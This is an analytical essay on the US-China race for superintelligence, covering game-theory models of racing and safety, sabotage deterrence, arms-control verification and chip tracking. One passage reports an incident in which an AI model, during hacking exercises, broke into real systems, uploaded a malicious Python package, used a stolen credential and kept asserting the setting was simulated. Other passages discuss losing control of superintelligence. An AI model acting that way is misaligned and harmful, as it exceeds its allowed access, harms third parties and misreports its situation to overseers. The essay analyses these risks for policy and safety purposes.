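People who think losing would be worse usually argue that the first state with far superior AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from a lesser advantage that would let a state subdue its enemies without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They suggest that superintelligence might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that works, so that its owner could attack without fearing retaliation.

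For this to happen, the leader must be well ahead when the crucial improvements begin, and those improvements must come quickly. The leader must also turn them into military power before its rival catches up, steals the model or attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that gradual progress would not be enough, because other states would see where it was heading and either keep up or intervene.

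A small lead might be enough if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of work would take a year. The best open Chinese model is about three months behind American ones, and a three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

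But the leader would still have only three calendar months before its rival could start the same process. Finding submarines requires sensors in the sea, and a missile shield requires interceptors, which factories have to build. Hacking is the main exception, but an attack that shut down a country's power grid would not disable its submarines at sea. A short lead therefore seems more likely to bring the lesser advantage than the decisive one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and still did not stop the Soviet Union from building them. That is a weak precedent, though, because atomic bombs, unlike AI, can't help design better versions of themselves.

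### When the winner can't control what it has built

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman then work out what else would follow from these assumptions.

A nuclear-armed rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before it was finished. A rival that had not noticed the danger would have no reason to attack, but then there would be no race. Data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide, so the leader would struggle to work in secret. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but in a race that close, neither side would have time to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk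 of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

If the leader avoided war, it would still have to control the system. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers' army. The sudden leap in ability that made the advantage decisive would leave little time to check that methods of control still worked, and competition would tempt both sides to spend less on them. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, which in the United States might end the democracy that winning the race was meant to protect.

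Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, so they accept that holding back while a rival races is worse than both sides racing. They reject the idea that a state should race when its rival is holding back. Their argument supports an agreement between the two sides, but gives little support to one side stopping alone.

The more dangerous superintelligence is to build, the less trust states would need to agree not to build it. In one of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if it holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman say states could cooperate with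 far less certainty, but that requires a much greater danger. If war, loss of control and tyranny together made building 60 per cent likely to end in ruin, it would be enough for a state to be 40 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

The example also treats defeat as being as bad as extinction, and not everyone would agree. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Hendrycks and colleagues report that he would accept a risk of at most three in a million.

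Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and losing to a rival that keeps control *d*. If only the rival builds, it can take its time, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is *p*. Then

- going without is worth 0.9*d*
- racing is worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *d*)/2

If *d* is 0, racing is better unless disaster is certain. If *d* is 0.5, going without is better once *p* is above 40 per cent, and if *d* is 0.8, once *p* is above 20 per cent. The premise that going without is worse can therefore be false for AI, but only if a government thinks it could tolerate a rival's lead or that a race would add much more danger.

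*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each should pause whatever the other does. If they worry less about it and are nearly level, both race. In intermediate cases, both would pause if each trusted the other, or the leader would pause while the laggard raced to overtake it.

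*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. But the formula has no term for disaster, so it leaves out the main reason to pause. The paper justifies this by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate risk while loss of control lies in the future, which is probably how some governments see it.

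Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, but developers do not fully control the models they have now. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept asserting that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

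Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. When the company recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. All the models stuck to their assigned task and never tried to hide what they did, and Anthropic thinks its usual safeguards would have stopped most of the incidents. These models are far from being able to defeat armies, but Anthropic learned how its model would behave only after it had done harm, and learning that late would be dangerous with a system that gave a decisive military advantage. Improving the newer models also took some months, which a close race might not allow.

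### How much safety would a racer give up?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how competition affects caution. In the two-team version, each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the higher *x* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

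Suppose neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each then has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also costs it ε/2, the added danger multiplied by its chance of winning. These balance when

*s* = μ/(2*e*)

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses

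*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*)

so weaker teams take more risks. If both teams know both capabilities, only the leader's margin, Δ, matters. The laggard would rather win at any safety level above (1 − *e*)*s* than let the leader win at *s*. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the laggard can't profitably overtake it, which happens at

*s* = Δ/*e*

Whenever one of these formulas gives more than 1, the team takes every precaution.

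In one example, two bitter enemies, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If neither knows either capability, both are fully safe. If each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If each knows both, the leader sees that it is only 0.3 ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

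| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger if the teams discover that they are almost level, or lower it, as in the last row, if they discover that they are far apart. Less enmity reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged in every case.

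In the model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. They find that if small leads usually decide the race, it is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. In their main example, this happens once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning. They expect small leads to matter most when a new technology is an improved version of an old one, a description that fits successive language models fairly well.

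*Safety Not Guaranteed*, also by Trager, with Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, concerns states that can wait until they understand a technology better. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. A more hostile laggard is dangerous when it is close enough to win by neglecting safety. Making the technology somewhat safer can backfire if it tempts a state to use a version it had thought too risky. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave like this. Participants' position in the race affected how many risks they took, though they took fewer when the risk to themselves was high.

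Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, despite the apparent benefits described above. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Suppose profits grow by 40 per cent a year if both race, and by 20 per cent if both go only as fast as safety research allows. Both do better at the slower pace if racing carries a risk of ruin of more than about 20 per cent a year. The companies race when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high enough, and either can last in between. But if the companies can hide new abilities for a while, one that cheats can build a lead before the other responds.

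The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits, so they ignore most of the harm a disaster would do. A government should give that harm more weight. However, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds in one version of a similar model that a severe danger can't stop a race unless the danger is still growing, because competitors who already live with it have little more to lose by continuing.

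### What safety costs in lead time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose rival is a bitter enemy can take every precaution without falling behind if the precautions would use up no more than its lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates how much of its lead the United States would lose this way. He estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. The safety laws then under discussion mostly required large companies to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they found. He estimates that the tests would cost about $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a leading model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 per cent of training costs. He allows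 another 1 per cent for later laws, which would leave America with 9.8 times China's computing power.

If a tenfold increase in computing power is equivalent to one to two years of progress, a 2 per cent increase in costs amounts to a delay of only three to six days. By the same conversion, selling China enough advanced chips to cut the American advantage in computing power to twofold, a possibility Alexander also discusses, would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months.

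His figure of one to two years for the lead looks too high, since Chinese models are only months behind, but losing a few days from a three-month lead would not matter much either. His assumption that safety costs money rather than time is more doubtful. A law that made a company stop training for two months would delay it by two months, however cheap the tests were. Withholding a finished model from the public delays a company less, because it can keep developing the next one.

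The estimate also covers only modest laws. Alexander considers what would happen if there were ten measures, each adding 10 per cent to costs. Together they would multiply costs by about 2.6 and cause a delay of five to ten months, longer than a three-month lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a rule that gives safety research about 15 per cent of computing power. Taking all of that from work on new abilities would cause a delay of four to seven weeks, but the rule takes it from computing power that would otherwise serve customers.

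Some company heads now want more than this. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Alexander's figures do not show that America could slow down this much alone and keep its lead. He replies that most people who want a pause want China to pause too, which need not reduce America's lead. Safety laws may also protect the lead, because measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre also make it harder for spies to break in and steal a model, which could erase months of advantage at once.

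### Stopping a rival instead of outrunning it

A state that falls behind might be able to sabotage its rival's project instead of accepting defeat, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that it would. A rival's superintelligence would endanger it whether or not the rival kept control, so it would have good reason to act before the work was finished. It could bribe insiders, corrupt the training, hack the cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long. If every government expects sabotage, none should try for a monopoly. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the situation.

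If they are right, going without is less dangerous than it looks, because a state that holds back can also restrain its rival. But it would have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Satellite images can show how many cooling units a data centre has, but not whether its training methods have improved. A government that misjudged its rival as badly as the Americans did during the missile gap might attack an ordinary data centre, or wait too long.

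Nuclear deterrence is also easier for a government to carry out than sabotage. The government only has to threaten retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage means striking first, on uncertain evidence, at a country that may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

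*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also criticises the proposal. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends it, quoting their complaint that the threat is "unilateral and coercive" and replying that they mistake self-defence for aggression. Each government would probably describe its own sabotage as self-defence and its rival's as an attack, and that disagreement could turn a limited strike into a war.

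In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest preparing to survive a rival's lead instead. They take the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy so that neither had to fear a first strike. RAND, the research organisation where they work, has also published an argument that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with the accidents and disruption it causes. Such preparations would help unless the leader's AI really could find every submarine, and a prepared government would have less reason to race.

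## Can an agreement to hold back be checked?

Two governments that would both rather not race each still need a way to check whether the other has stopped. The fourth premise of the argument for building is that no such way exists. This is seldom literally true, because a government can open its bases, factories and laboratories to foreign inspectors, and with enough of them it could hide very little. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments that could save a lot of money by limiting their weapons so rarely agree to such inspections.

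One argument against inspections is that inspectors learn too much. Someone who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also sees how the owner guards it and what else is there, which would help an attacker. This problem is known as the transparency–security trade-off.

### How much openness is enough

In their model, state A watches state B, which has promised not to arm. If B cheats, it pays a cost *k* and has a chance λ of getting the weapon in each period. If the attempt fails, A still notices it with probability τ. A successful weapon becomes known at once. B has no reason to cheat if

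δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and is the most A could offer B for good behaviour. *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B, and δ is the weight B gives to the next period.

Suppose δ is practically 1, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If B has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, A must be able to catch at least 39 per cent of failed attempts, rising to 94 per cent if B's chance is 20 per cent. A weapon that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

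This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because B will refuse any inspection that reveals so much that A would rather attack or arm than keep the bargain. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Sometimes B doesn't have to open up, because A already learns enough from spies and satellites. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could always reach a deal, even over a weapon that B could build quickly and A could answer only slowly.

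The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since A might punish B for something B had not done.

### Battleships, palaces and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to count, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have checked a limit on air or land forces, and Britain didn't want them to discover how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and might have stopped believing it if it had learned of the shortage. The powers never agreed on limits for aircraft or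 armies.

Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied inspections in Germany after 1918 as proof that close supervision could work. That seems too generous to the inspections, because by the mid-1920s the German army was arranging to train pilots secretly in the Soviet Union, where the Allies had no inspectors.

Another of their cases is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and germ weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons work and also guarded him. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear what inspectors would learn. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without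 the trade-off there would have been no war. The evidence doesn't fully support that claim, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

The Cold War cases are more convincing because the outcome changed when the means of checking did. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites could count missile silos from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. Under the plan that led to the 1987 treaty, inspectors would watch a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

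The trade-off better explains which weapons the treaties covered than why leaders wanted treaties. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to prevent war and to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Both had an interest in these goals regardless of what their satellites could detect.

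Detecting a violation also achieves little if nobody acts on it. According to a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process. The history of the 1987 treaty partly supports this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not leave until 2019.

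### Detecting a nuclear test

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* says the crisis gave the first impetus to real arms control. The ban was also easy to check from outside, as Fermi and Rabi had expected in 1949.

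A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive particles, which aircraft can collect on filters thousands of kilometres downwind. It also produces very low-pitched sound that instruments can record on other continents. The explosion flashes twice because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, until it thins enough to let the light through. The first American satellites built to detect tests, launched in October 1963, looked for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, and later ones also watched for the double flash.

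Rock traps most of the debris from an underground test, so other countries have to rely mainly on vibrations in the ground. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. An explosion therefore produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong compression waves. In 1963 scientists could not reliably tell small tests from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out of that year's treaty, and the two superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

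Detection has improved a great deal since. A 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear tests has never come into force, but its organisation runs a network of about 300 monitoring stations. The network recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton, and two weeks later a station in Canada found traces of radioactive xenon from it.

But a country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In an American experiment in 1966, this made the vibrations about 70 times weaker. In February 2026 the United States accused China of using this method to hide a small test in June 2020. China denied it, and the recorded vibrations were too faint to settle the matter. Monitoring for tests also can't reveal a bomb that is never tested, and South Africa built six nuclear bombs without a confirmed test.

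### Germs in ordinary laboratories

A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and its operators can sterilise it before an inspector arrives. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, inside a real drug industry for nearly two decades. Inspectors would need frequent access to many buildings that hold companies' secrets and governments' research on biological defences. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum openness needed to detect cheating is high, and the maximum that states can safely allow is low.

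The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft scheme, arguing that it would expose American secrets without catching determined cheats. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on the agenda, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. They had not created an inspection system by then, and their final deadline is a review conference due by 2027.

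President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. AI could search scientific papers, equipment sales and satellite photographs for anything unusual. Such a search might have revealed a programme as large as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, but it could not show what was growing in a particular tank.

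### What can outsiders see of AI?

Training the most advanced AI takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. The chips usually sit in large data centres that need a lot of electricity and cooling equipment, much of it visible from space. Like a limit on battleships, a limit on this kind of training would therefore be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons.

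Counting from space is imprecise, however. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia was almost four times their lowest. Satellite images can show that the site exists and is large, but they are poor evidence of whether it exceeds a particular limit. They also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

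Other parts of AI development leave almost nothing to see. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the agreement bans. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, perhaps a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and let monitors watch it.

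An H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. Sixteen would take about five years to reach the limit, and a thousand would take a month. A thousand chips would use about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories, so a satellite would probably never pick out the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore argues that governments should track the chips rather than hope to find secret data centres.

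### Following the chips

Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and later check that it was still where its owner said. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several overlapping checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. Suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment could disclose their sales. Inspectors could compare a data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Cameras, which most data centres already have, could show whether anyone moved the chips. A secret project spread over many small sites would be harder for inspectors to find, but protected whistle-blowers could still report it, and records of who had held each chip could show that some were missing.

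The harder task is to find out what the chips at a known site are doing. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, while serving customers requires only small groups to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses limiting the connections between groups so that a data centre could serve customers but not efficiently train a large model. This would work less well if researchers found ways to train over slow connections.

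Another possibility is to record the work each chip does and repeat a random sample of it on a separate machine. If the machine repeated one piece of work in every thousand, and a cheat ran 10,000 pieces of forbidden training, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the machine would need to report only whether the results matched the owner's declaration, so inspectors would never see the model.

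| Check | What it could reveal | Main cost or weakness | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs and power data | Large data centres | Misses small or disguised sites | Already in use |
| Whistle-blowers | Secret projects of any size | Dangerous for them in a closed state | As soon as governments protect them |
| Chip records and counts | Missing chips | Owners have already scattered or smuggled many chips | Soon for new chips, slower for old ones |
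| Inspectors and cameras | Hidden rooms, moved chips | Exposes commercial secrets and weak points | Soon after an agreement |
| Limits on connections, repeated samples | Forbidden training at known sites | Both sides must trust the equipment | After more research and testing |
| Security features inside chips | What a chip is running, perhaps where it is | Chips already sold lack them | With a new generation of chips |

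Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking an agreement. Coe and Vaynman think inspectors usually cost a negligible amount compared with arming, and this is probably true of AI too, since a large data centre costs billions of dollars.

The trade-off between transparency and security is more serious. Most leading data centres belong to companies and hold few military secrets, so they should be easier to open to inspectors than a missile base. But they contain the models, and a stolen model could erase a lead overnight. Inspectors would also learn how the cooling and power systems worked, which would help a saboteur. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to sabotage each other's dangerous projects, and a government that expects the same will hesitate to let inspectors in. Equipment that gives only yes-or-no answers would help, provided that neither side could tamper with it.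 Saddam's experience with the CIA gives governments reason to doubt any assurance of that.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Their officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

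Later that week, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The next round of talks was due by November, but neither government appears to have published an account of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

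Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence" but also said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

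The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. Compliance would be almost impossible to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a programmer could remove the approval step in minutes. Both governments may keep the promise anyway, because no commander wants his own weapons to start a war by mistake. The incident channel needs no inspectors either, and could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

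Small agreements might lead to larger ones. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen suggested that the United States and China might start with something easy, such as farm trade, and build trust from there. He described AI and chip exports as more contentious.

A treaty like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is a long way from any of this. Trump's opposition to global rules is the immediate obstacle, but there are stronger objections to the treaty itself. A limit that low would stop companies from training useful models as well as dangerous ones. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because they would let a country that cheated do more with fewer chips. Governments would then have to police what scientists study, which would be intrusive, and compliance would be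 hard to check for the same reason it is with germ research. A higher limit, with tests before release, would block less useful work and require countries to reveal fewer secrets, but it would leave both countries closer to whatever danger they were trying to avoid.

### If training gets cheaper

Checks on nuclear tests have improved because instruments have become more sensitive and the explosions are still hard to hide. With AI, checks could get worse, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

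Suppose better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds every year, which is close to some estimates for recent years. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ calculations would need about 4 × 10²². The 16 chips that would have taken five years to train it could do so in about ten weeks. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would soon be registering the computers of universities and small businesses.

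The checks would still be useful at first. If the largest training runs today use 1,000 times as many calculations as the proposed limit, and methods improve at the same rate, a run within the limit could match them in a little over six years. An agreement would probably slow progress, since it would forbid the large experiments that researchers use to test new methods. But AI systems that did the research themselves could shorten the delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

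Falling costs matter less for an agreement between two leading states than for a permanent ban on everyone. The United States and China might only want to avoid racing each other for the next few years, while development still requires enormous data centres. Checks that worked for six years could be enough for such an agreement, but they would not stop a small group from training a dangerous model after that.
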